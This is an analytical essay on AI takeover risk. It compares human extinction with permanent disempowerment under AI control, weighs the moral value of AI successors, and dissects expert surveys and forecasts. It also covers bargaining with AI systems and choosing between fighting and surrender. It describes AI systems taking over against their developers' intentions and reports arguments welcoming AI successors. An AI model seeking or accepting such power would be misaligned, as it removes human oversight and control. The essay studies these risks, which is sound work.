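In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out six premises about power-seeking AI that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. The first five start with people being able to build advanced planning systems and end with those systems permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. The argument also relies on a sixth premise, that this disempowerment, being permanent and unintended, would be an existential catastrophe.

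Carlsmith gave the sixth premise a probability of 95% and said he had not thought about it very much. It has little effect on his total, since multiplying the first five probabilities gives 5.4% and including the sixth gives about 5.1%. (In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.) But without the sixth premise, the argument would show only that humans may lose power, not why that would be a disaster.

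Carlsmith considers several reasons why a future built by AI systems might have some value by default. One is that intelligent minds might all arrive at the same goals, perhaps because those goals are right. He finds this unconvincing, because a system programmed to lose at chess would not discover that it ought to win if it were made more intelligent. Another is that intelligent agents might learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them. He finds this harder to assess, but notes that many clever, strategic people have committed atrocities, and that an AI far stronger than humans may gain little from being nice to them. AI systems might also be happy or share some human values, which could make the future they built worth something.

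The idea that an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's potential, which Ord links to the best futures still open to humanity, depends on what "open" means. Carlsmith points out that a wonderful future may still be open in the sense that the AI systems in charge could create it if they wanted to, much as jumping out of a window is open to a person. On that reading, humans whom AI systems keep on a reserve have lost no potential if those systems could hand back the galaxies but never will. If one instead counts how likely each future is, merely learning that the universe is smaller than expected could qualify as a catastrophe, because it lowers the expected value of the future. Carlsmith leaves the problem unsolved. For humans on a reserve, likelihood seems the more sensible guide, since they gain nothing from galaxies they will never receive.

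Carlsmith thinks that AI systems may eventually have just claims to political rights and autonomy, and that sharing power with them may be the right path. He does not say that humans have a deep right to rule whatever they build. His concern about unintended disempowerment is that humans could lose control before they understand the choice. Disempowerment would then be bad partly because humans would lose the chance to think the choice through, even if the AI systems went on to do something quite good. In a later interview for the podcast The Trajectory, he described a worthy successor as a civilization guided toward greater wisdom with AI as a set of tools, rather than as a single entity that takes over from people.

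### The loss that money can't fix

Nesov expects people under a mature AI to live well, but he accepts that permanent disempowerment is still a loss. He thinks the only loss would be that people have a smaller share of matter and energy than they could otherwise have had, because that is the only thing a superintelligence would be short of. In his view, the AI could easily provide everything else, and could even leave people difficult problems of their own to solve.

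A small share of matter and energy limits how far each person can develop. Nesov imagines people who want to grow until they match the most powerful AI systems. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, and a mind spread over several stars would wait years for signals to travel between its parts. After the stars burn out, a civilization with less stored energy will also have to shrink or stop sooner.

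If the endowment were divided equally among the people alive now, each would get half a galaxy. In a remnant with a billionth of the resources, each would get about 50 stars. In a remnant with the Sun's full output, each would get more than 2,000 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. These shares are equally good for anyone who wants a life of roughly the present kind, and differ only for someone who wants to become a vast mind or live for trillions of years. Nesov's loss is therefore large on the total view. On a person-affecting view, it is large if people have these ambitions, but otherwise close to nothing.

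The loss from disempowerment could also be large on the Lexical View, discussed by Parfit, which holds that no number of mediocre lives could have as much value as a single blissful one. If the best lives needed the resources of a great many stars, a surviving remnant of humanity could not live any of them. On this view, no number of contented people in the remnant could make up for that loss.

Nesov's claim that this is the only unavoidable loss is harder to accept. People under a keeper also lack any power to check it, even if it gives them many stars. Pettit calls this domination. Nesov answers that superintelligent AI will govern humanity whether or not people align it with their interests, so being governed does not result from failing to align it. He compares it to living under the laws of physics, which determine everything people do without forcing their will. But if humans had chosen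 the system and its aims, they would at least have exercised control once, over the most important decision they ever made.

### What the AI civilization might be worth

The worked example gave the AI civilization a value of 0. If that value is wrong, the comparison between takeover and human control is wrong too. In 2018 Christiano wrote that his best guess for the most important question in moral philosophy at the time was which AI systems would make good successors.

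Christiano separates two properties that are easy to confuse. An AI might be able to suffer or flourish, in which case people should care how they treat it, or it might want things that would be good to bring about. A conscious AI could have the first property and still want to turn the galaxies into something pointless. Christiano thinks what the AI wants matters most for the long-run future. People who sympathize with AI systems tend to picture them as children making strange art across the universe. He thinks it is just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo maximizing profit, or some meaningless goal descended from profit. He also worries that developers will be able to design systems that seem sympathetic, making people who doubt them look like moral monsters.

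Even so, he does not think every unaligned AI would be worthless. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned future is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

His strangest example is a simulated alien civilization that evolved much as humans did. Suppose every civilization ran such a simulation and handed its world to the people inside, instead of risking extinction by building AI from scratch. Each would lose its own world, but its counterparts in other simulations would gain one, and none would face the 10% risk. Selfish civilizations could exploit the arrangement by accepting a world without giving one up, so the simulators would need to test for kindness first. Christiano calls the plan hideously intractable, but he concludes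 from it that an AI with a history like ours may deserve the same consideration we would hope for from aliens, so at least some unaligned systems are probably good successors.

He guessed that the value of what unaligned AI systems do might recover about 25% of what humanity loses by building them, and said that more thought might change this estimate to 0% or to above 90%. At 25%, a takeover in the worked example destroys three-quarters of the future's value instead of all of it. On the total view, leaving the surviving humans a billionth of the galaxies hardly changes this. If they use each galaxy four times as well as the AI does, their share adds three-quarters of a billionth of the future's value. If the AI used galaxies better than humans would, the humans' share would be a waste on the total view, which many people will take as a reason to doubt that view. None of this matters on a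 view that counts only people alive now, because an AI civilization, however good, doesn't benefit the people it killed.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* challenges the common assumption that a civilization of unaligned AIs would be close to worthless. The paper suggests that this assumption may come from the stereotype of the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that fills the universe with paperclips. Unaligned AIs might be conscious, perhaps more so than humans. Most humans don't try to create as much wellbeing as possible, so a future directed by humans might not be full of happy lives either. The case for keeping humans in control is therefore uncertain on the total view, but much clearer for anyone who cares about the human species in particular or about people alive today. One reply is that humans might become more altruistic if they had a long time to reflect, and that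 a few altruists with vast resources could outweigh everyone else, though nobody has good evidence about either possibility.

Human control could also go badly for the AI systems. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both the danger of those systems threatening humanity and that of humanity mistreating them. A human-directed future that depended on the labour of billions of suffering AI systems would be worth less than 1 and could be worse than extinction.

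Others welcome the idea of AI successors. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed everyone, and called it arrogant to think that the human form should last forever. The Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The most charitable version of this position is that humans are one stage in a longer history, and that few people regret that humans replaced their own ancestors.

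In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that minds matter whatever they are made of, and they want humanity to build superintelligence someday. But they argue that the systems people are now on course to build would not create anything worth having. Such a system might not be conscious. Even if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds, since most possible minds don't value other minds. An AI that cared nothing for variety would also prevent everyone else's civilizations from ever existing, so people who want a diverse universe have to care who controls it.

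In a parable by Soares, an engineer who values complexity is confident that AI will have complex goals. The AI then kills everyone, along with young alien civilizations around other stars, and fills the galaxies with very complex puppet shows that nobody watches, in which no two puppets ever say the same thing. If an AI takeover also killed aliens, it could be worse on the total view than an asteroid that wiped out humanity but left the rest of the universe untouched.

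Yudkowsky and Soares also say that killing everyone who stands in the way of a better future is wrong in its own right. This would be a good objection to Sutton even if the successors were wonderful. It applies less directly to a comfortable remnant, in which the successors take the universe but leave people alive. In that case, the reply depends almost entirely on a prediction about what AI systems will want. Someone who expected them to be kind and curious could share all of Yudkowsky and Soares's values and still welcome the handover. But that person would need to be confident about minds that don't yet exist, and couldn't reverse the decision if the prediction turned out to be wrong. Christiano is more hopeful about successors, but he still prefers aligned AI because people could hand over the universe later if it seemed right.

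### Survival and the quality of the future

Even if humans keep control, they may waste most of the future's potential value. The philosopher William MacAskill starts from this possibility in *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organization Forethought. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) observes that people who work on the long-term future mostly try to prevent futures with roughly zero value, by reducing the risk of extinction or misaligned AI takeover. He thinks making good futures better may be at least as important.

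*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*. Surviving, or *S*, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing, or *F*, is how good the future is expected to be if that loss is avoided. With invented figures of 75% for *S* and 20% of the best possible future for *F*, the product is 0.15. Removing all risk would raise it to 0.20, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.75, a gain 12 times as large.

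Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* uses a model in which humanity fails to survive if anything soon locks it into a future with almost no value. Permanent disempowerment by AI systems with no worthwhile aims counts as such a failure. A future in which healthy people live on a reserve for thousands of years would therefore count as a failure to survive, as extinction does. This grouping follows from the total view, or something near it. Someone who cares mostly about people alive now would most want to distinguish these two outcomes, which the model merges.

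The model also changes how bad it would be to lose control. If human-directed futures reach only 20% of the best possible value on average, an AI civilization worth 15% would be only a little worse, but one worth nothing would mean losing the full 20%. So the more pessimistic someone is about what humans will do with the universe, the more their judgment of losing control depends on how much value they think AI successors would create. MacAskill's near-zero figure for misaligned takeover is based on the assumption that such successors would create almost none.

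Whether *F* is low depends on how hard it is to reach a very good future. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* explains that working on flourishing matters only if the expected future falls well short of the best one, which could be true if the best future is an extremely narrow target. Someone who thinks value rises slowly with resources might see little shortfall, because a decent civilization would already have most of what matters. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that people may not be able to improve the long-run future on purpose. People know roughly how to lower some extinction risks, but they know much less about how to make a civilization wiser a million years from now.

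He proposes aiming for viatopia, a temporary state from which society can guide itself toward a near-best future, rather than for a detailed utopia. A remnant could be happier and more peaceful than any society in that state. Its residents might even work out the best use of the galaxies, but they could bring it about only if the keeper happened to agree with them.

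## What surveys and forecasts say about each outcome

The most often quoted estimate comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which AI researchers give a single probability that covers either human extinction or disempowerment. The research project AI Impacts has run the survey four times since 2016.

### One question for two outcomes

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey, which invited researchers who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part. Nearly all the participants answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a question, each asking for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they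 set a deadline.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future AI advances** | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| **Human inability to control future advanced AI systems** | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| **Future AI advances, within the next 100 years** | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Depending on the version of the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. One sentence in the paper uses "greater than 10%", but the abstract and the chart both use 10% or more. The chart is right, because no version had a median above 10%, as one would have if 51.4% of its respondents had answered above 10%.

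AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. On the general version of the question, the mean was 18.3% and the median had doubled to 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less in the venues the survey uses to find participants.

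The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion has changed. If many people answer either 5% or 10%, the median stays at 5% until about half of respondents give 10% or more, and then it jumps. That share was already close to half in 2023, and the mean has since risen by only about two percentage points. The spread of opinion is more striking than the change. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the newer answers runs from 1% to 25%, so there is no expert consensus for an outsider to adopt.

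### Why the answer is not an extinction probability

An answer to the merged question sets only an upper limit on the probability of extinction. Three researchers could all answer 10% and still disagree about how likely extinction is. One may think that any AI that took control would kill everyone, and so put the full 10% on extinction. Another may agree with Greenblatt that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, which means 2.5% for extinction and 7.5% for disempowerment with survivors. A third may fear only the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and put almost nothing on extinction.

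The word "similarly" is also a problem. The question covers disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction, but "severe" could refer to how thoroughly people lose power or to how bad the result is. People living on a comfortable reserve would have lost nearly all their power. A researcher who holds the total view may consider that almost as bad as extinction and include it, while one who cares mainly about people alive today may leave it out. So two researchers with the same expectations about the future could give different probabilities because they disagree about ethics.

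Reports of the survey often leave out the disempowerment half of the question. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* does so in its headline, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the 14.4% mean an extinction risk. Grace and colleagues made this mistake easy by putting their results under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

The survey also asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", had a median of 5% and a mean of 9% in 2023. Because these answers are close to those on the merged question, Grace and colleagues suggest that people mostly had extinction or similar disempowerment in mind. They may be right, but the answers still don't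 separate extinction from disempowerment. Someone who expected humans to be kept in a comfortable reserve could also have put that outcome under "on balance bad".

Asking about each outcome separately would not be enough if the researchers published only medians, because readers cannot reliably add medians together. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 round, gives medians of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% for the five kinds of impact. These total 80%, although each person's answers should have totalled 100%. Readers could add means instead, provided that the outcomes cannot happen together.

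### How much the wording matters

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the AI Impacts survey framed the question. Other critics suspect that people already worried about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this suspicion fairly well. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Among those who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer was still 5%.

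The concern that framing affected the answers is harder to dismiss. Losing control of AI systems is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet people who read the version about control gave higher probabilities on average in both 2022 and 2023. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

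Other changes in wording can shift estimates far more. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. People gave much lower numbers when they first saw example odds for unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might be less easily swayed, but a 5% median could still partly reflect a habit of using 5% to mean "unlikely".

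Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand on a slightly altered version of the merged question. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 researchers and experts, which also combined extinction with a comparable loss of control over the future. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, while other respondents thought it was low or refused to guess.

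AI models' estimates vary much less than researchers' do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the merged question to 241 models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 2023 researchers. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models have probably learned from the published surveys. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, but this doesn't show whether they predicted that anyone would survive it.

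### Forecasts that separate the outcomes

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked about extinction by itself. Participants were experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. These were the medians for AI causing each by 2100:

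| | Extinction | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts on AI** | 3% | 12% |
| **Superforecasters** | 0.38% | 2.13% |

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives only a figure near 3% for extinction and leaves out the superforecasters' lower estimate. Superforecasters are better at forecasting in general, but their record is mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and it is hard to say how much their skill helps with an event that has never happened.

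Subtracting the tournament's 3% from AI Impacts' 5% does not show that experts put 2% on disempowerment with survivors, because the two figures come from different people and use different deadlines and definitions. Medians also cannot validly be subtracted or added.

The tournament's two categories also count only deaths, so an AI takeover that killed nobody would fall into neither. A takeover that left 4,000 people alive on a reserve would count as extinction, while one that left 6,000 would count only as a catastrophe, although those 6,000 might be no better off.

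Newer forecasts also cover disasters that fall short of extinction. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr reports that in late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. IDM describes a study in which 272 experts considered 24 types of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so an expert could give such harm a 10% chance while holding almost any view about extinction.

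The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking about disempowerment in an adversarial collaboration published in 2024, in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. It had 11 participants who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group's median forecast for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, which covered extinction and unrecoverable collapse, was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes that included very low human wellbeing, the medians were about 40% and 30%.

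The concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' on the question about 2100, but only a third higher on the question about the long run. Many of the sceptics apparently doubted that AI would ruin humanity soon but were not confident that the long-run future would be good. Someone who read only the figures for 2100 could easily mistake them for optimists.

The collaboration also asked about AI displacing humans as the main force in the world. This question is about control, not deaths, so it could cover a future where humanity survives but has no power. It could also cover a transfer of power that people wanted and benefited from, so predicting this outcome doesn't necessarily mean predicting disaster.

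An October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), asked about the two fears separately. It found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. The share who considered loss of control likely but not destruction could be anywhere from 10% to 47%, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. The poll didn't ask whether a loss of control would be permanent, or whether "destroy humanity" meant killing everyone.

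### Individual estimates side by side

People who work on AI risk often give a personal probability of "doom", and lists of these estimates circulate widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes a list that runs from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that doom can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe, and some of the figures change a great deal with the definition.

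Christiano's figure on that list, 46%, comes from a 2023 post in which he gave probabilities for several outcomes. It is his probability that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put 22% on an AI takeover and 20% on most humans dying within those ten years, with takeover accounting for 11 of those 20 percentage points. At least 26 of his 46 percentage points are therefore for futures in which humanity has irreversibly messed up its prospects but most people are still alive ten years on. A list that included only deaths could accurately give his figure as 20%.

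In September 2026, several researchers spoke specifically about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said a 10% chance did not seem unreasonable (NDTV, *Will AI End Humanity?*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave higher estimates (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Christiano instead warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and his quoted sentence does not mention extinction, although the article's headline does (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

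| | Estimate | What counts | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hubinger** | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| **Hinton** | About 10% | AI kills all humans | Possibly within a decade |
| **Irving** | About 50% | Extinction | None given |
| **Williams** | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| **Christiano (2023)** | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | Within ten years of powerful AI |
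| **Carlsmith (2022)** | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe from permanent disempowerment | By 2070 |
| **Greenblatt** | About 25% | Extinction, including forced replacement | Within 300 years, if AI takes over |
| **A critic of Greenblatt** | 29% | Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | None given |

The estimates in this table are almost all answers to different questions. Williams's 70% can't be compared directly with Hubinger's 10%, because Williams assumed that nobody regulates or slows down AI. If he thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the risk, his overall figure would be 35%. Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction if there is a takeover. For someone who considers a takeover 20% likely, that contributes 5 percentage points to the overall chance of extinction.

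The estimate in the last row comes from a critic's reply to Greenblatt's notes. The critic puts 29% on extinction or a tiny remnant, 8% on AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% on it killing fewer than 1%. The critic expects superintelligent AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone, because humans would fight back and either stop it early or lose every means of defence. The critic compares this to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board and few kill an intermediate share.

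Grouping near-extinction with extinction makes sense if the aim is to count deaths. The critic says a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. This matches the other figures if nearly everyone dies in the first group, about half die in the second, and the third group contains no takeovers, since (29 + 4)/37 is about 0.89.

But sorting futures by the number of deaths doesn't show whether humans keep control. Under the critic's categories, a takeover that killed nobody but confined eight billion people forever would belong in the 63%, alongside futures in which humanity stays in charge. We also can't tell from the critic's 29% whether humanity is more likely to go extinct or to survive in captivity. That difference hardly matters on the total view, but it could matter more than anything else in the forecast to someone who cares whether there are any more human generations.

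### Which outcome people think is worse

Surveys that merge the outcomes leave respondents to judge which losses of power are as severe as extinction. The main experiments on how people make such judgements are by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, who put Parfit's question to 2,507 people from the British and American public and British student populations. Most thought extinction should be prevented, but in the basic version few found it uniquely bad, meaning that the step from near-extinction to extinction was a larger loss than the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction.

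Two further versions help explain why. When the catastrophes struck zebras instead of humans, 44% of British participants found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 23% in the basic version. When the catastrophes sterilized people instead of killing them, 47% did. Everyone could then live out their life, and the larger catastrophe differed mainly in that nobody would come after them. The researchers concluded that in the basic version people focus on the immediate death and suffering of other humans, which partly distracts them from the loss of the future.

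People who react mainly to deaths may consider disempowerment mild if the takeover causes no immediate deaths, even if humanity loses its whole future. Reminding people of the long-term future made more of them find extinction uniquely bad, and it might also make them more concerned about permanent confinement. But it could also make them value survival more, because even a remnant of humanity would have descendants.

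These experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger, because the survivors in them were not under anyone's control. A direct test would keep Parfit's structure and change the middle outcome:

- Humans keep control of their future.
- Everyone survives in comfort, but AI systems control them permanently.
- AI systems kill everyone.

Participants would rank the three outcomes and then choose the larger of the two steps between adjacent ones. The experimenters could vary how many people die in the takeover, how well the survivors live, and how good the human-controlled future would have been. Some participants might rank comfortable confinement above human control. The results would describe what people value and could not settle which view is right, but they would help interpret researchers' answers to a question about "similarly severe" disempowerment.

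### Questions that would separate the outcomes

A survey could separate the outcomes by asking people to divide 100% among descriptions of the world in 2100, such as:

- No biological humans are alive.
- Humans are alive and mostly live well, but AI systems control civilization and humans have no realistic way to regain influence.
- Humans are alive in the same powerless position, but mostly live badly.
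- Humans have lost most of their influence to AI systems but could realistically regain it.
- A small group of humans rules everyone else through AI systems.
- Humans broadly share influence over civilization's course.

These descriptions avoid "severe" and "catastrophe", so people could give a forecast without first making an ethical judgement. Any survey would still have to settle hard cases, such as whether uploads count as living humans. It should also specify the size of any surviving population, since 4,000 survivors and four billion survivors would both fit the second description.

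A question about extinction by 2100 would not count cases where a small group of survivors died out later. Researchers could ask a follow-up question, "If AI systems take control of civilization against their developers' intentions, what is the chance that no humans are alive 300 years later?" The answers could be compared directly with Greenblatt's estimate, at least if the survey also used his rules about forced replacement. Asking separately for the chance of a takeover would show whether people disagree about how likely it is or about what would happen afterward.

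A forecasting tournament couldn't reward a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the reward, and nobody in 2100 could be sure that disempowerment was permanent. Researchers could at least check whether forecasts are consistent by asking one randomly chosen group for the combined probability of extinction and permanent disempowerment, and another for the probability of each. If the separate estimates added up to much more on average, asking about the outcomes separately would be inflating people's estimates.

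## Which outcome should guide work on AI risk

Separate estimates of the chances of extinction and disempowerment would be useful mainly if they changed what people did about AI. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether they would. Some give priority to human survival, and others to keeping humans in control. Still others think the distinction changes little in practice, because preventing an AI takeover would prevent both outcomes.

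### Three views of what comes first

Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, gives priority to preventing extinction. Replying to a survey about how people could build resilience to AI, he objected that its questions assumed humans would still exist, and wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He thinks disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, through either a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of influence. He believes only an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems would be sufficient.

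Krueger expects extinction and disempowerment to happen together, so he doesn't have to choose between them. Someone who expects some humans to survive disempowerment needs a further argument for putting survival first. The best one is probably that the survivors might recover. Suppose they have a 1% chance of escaping AI control and regaining the whole future. Even on the total view, their survival is then worth about 1% of that future's value, ten million times as much as if they kept a billionth of the resources forever. But losing control still destroys 99% of the expected value, so the argument makes survival much more important without putting it ahead of keeping control.

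Believing that extinction is likely can also weaken the motive for long-term work. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models people who give less weight to future benefits because they, or all of humanity, might be dead by then. According to its full title, acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. For example, if humanity faced an unavoidable 2% risk of extinction every year, there would be only a 36% chance that anyone was alive in 50 years to benefit from work done today. In this example, the effect comes entirely from risk that people can't remove, so it is no reason to ignore a danger they can remove.

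Soares gives priority to human control of the future. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says he has not thought much about whether humanity might keep some small future, because it matters little compared with securing the cosmic endowment. But he also expects a takeover to kill everyone, so Nesov is a clearer example of someone who would prioritize control even if people survived. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov expects people will probably survive and live well, but he still regards the loss of nearly all the universe's resources as a reason to delay AI for a very long time.

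Greenblatt thinks the choice between these priorities rarely matters. In his notes for Redwood Research, he says that on typical worldviews, moderate disagreement about deaths probably shouldn't much change what people do, even for someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover rises from 10% to 90%. Christiano has a similar attitude, because he considers a takeover's chance of killing billions unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and because he also cares a lot about humanity building an excellent civilization, not just about whether people die.

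Christiano's second reason holds for anyone who shares his concern for civilization, because a takeover would ruin what he hopes civilization will become whether or not it kills people. His first reason shows that AI risk is serious across the whole range, but not that it deserves the same effort throughout. Suppose a donor cares only about preventing extinction. Lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point lowers the chance of extinction by 0.9 points if takeovers are 90% likely to kill everyone, but by only 0.1 points if they are 10% likely to. This ninefold difference could easily lead the donor to work on engineered pandemics instead. A donor who mainly wants humans to keep control would count the full percentage point in both cases.

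### Choices that affect one outcome more than the other

Developers could try to give AI systems a little concern for people that would persist even if other attempts to align them failed. This would affect whether anyone survives an AI takeover but would do little to prevent one, because an AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on humans would still have reason to take the rest.

Soares considers this a poor fallback. He thinks that getting a highly capable AI to care about humans even a tiny bit after it has reflected on its values is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that if training made AI systems care about humans in the right way, they probably wouldn't take over. On this view, the fallback helps only if training succeeds enough to save lives but not enough to prevent a takeover. Greenblatt considers that combination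 fairly likely, which would make the fallback much more valuable.

The fallback could also make developers less careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that it lowers the chance of extinction after a takeover from 50% to 25%, but relying on it raises the chance of a takeover from 20% to 30%. The overall chance of extinction falls from 10% to 7.5%, while the chance of disempowerment with survivors rises from 10% to 22.5%. People who prioritize preventing extinction should accept this trade, while those who prioritize keeping human control should refuse it. Both groups should also worry about a botched attempt at the fallback. Greenblatt says that an AI with preferences about humans picked up from training might create a future somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably much less bad than one in which an AI deliberately maximized suffering.

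**Bargaining with AI systems.** People could offer an AI resources in return for not attempting a takeover. Suppose the AI thinks an attempt has a 50% chance of winning everything and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will accept only a guaranteed share of more than half. An impatient AI would accept less. If the rewards of a takeover would arrive ten years later than those of the deal, and each year of delay reduced their value to the AI by 10%, a share of about 17% would be enough.

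Such a deal can prevent both outcomes if people make it early. An AI that was almost certain to win would demand almost everything, so a late deal might keep people alive but leave them nearly as powerless as a takeover would. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes cases where AI systems gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deal. A forecast could therefore show a low risk of takeover in his sense and still describe a future where humans have traded away most of their influence.

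People could also offer to reward any AI that takes over and then spares them. Christiano points out that humans would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. Such an offer could reduce the risk of extinction, but it would not help people keep control. It might make a takeover slightly more attractive, because the AI would collect the reward on top of everything else it gained.

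Shelters, food stocks and fast vaccine production could save lives during a conflict with AI systems, even if the AI systems eventually won. Greenblatt thinks measures that don't prevent an eventual takeover could still reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts.

Protection could also help people keep control, because threats of mass killing would work less well against people who could survive an attack. But an AI could not be sure that survivors beyond its reach were harmless, which might give it a reason to attack them more thoroughly.

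The two priorities conflict most sharply if people have to choose between fighting and surrendering. Suppose fighting gives a 30% chance of keeping control, a 40% chance of survival without power and a 30% chance of extinction, while surrender guarantees survival without power. On the total view, fighting is worth about 0.3 of a good future and surrender almost nothing. If only people alive now count, and life without power is nine-tenths as good as life with control, surrender is worth 0.9 and fighting only 0.66. Governments that agree on the probabilities could therefore make opposite choices because they value the outcomes differently.

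Preventing takeover does not help if people gradually lose power to AI systems that do what their owners ask. Nesov also expects people to give up control to their own AI systems voluntarily. Measures against these losses include keeping governments dependent on their citizens and ensuring that officials can still understand and reverse AI systems' decisions. These measures protect human control directly, and they might prevent a later extinction by preserving people's ability to secure what they need. They could also lead to deaths if, for example, slow human approval delayed the response to a fast-moving pandemic.

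*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the sceptical argument that only alignment needs work today, because aligned superintelligence would solve the other problems AI creates. This is plausible for technical problems but less plausible for lost influence, because an obedient superintelligence would restore power to ordinary people only if whoever controlled it wanted that. If governments and companies no longer needed ordinary people by then, it might be too late for those people to insist.

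Greenblatt's claim therefore holds up well for deciding whether to worry about AI takeover at all. It is less useful for deciding what else to do, and it does not cover gradual loss of power, which his definition of takeover excludes.

### How long to wait

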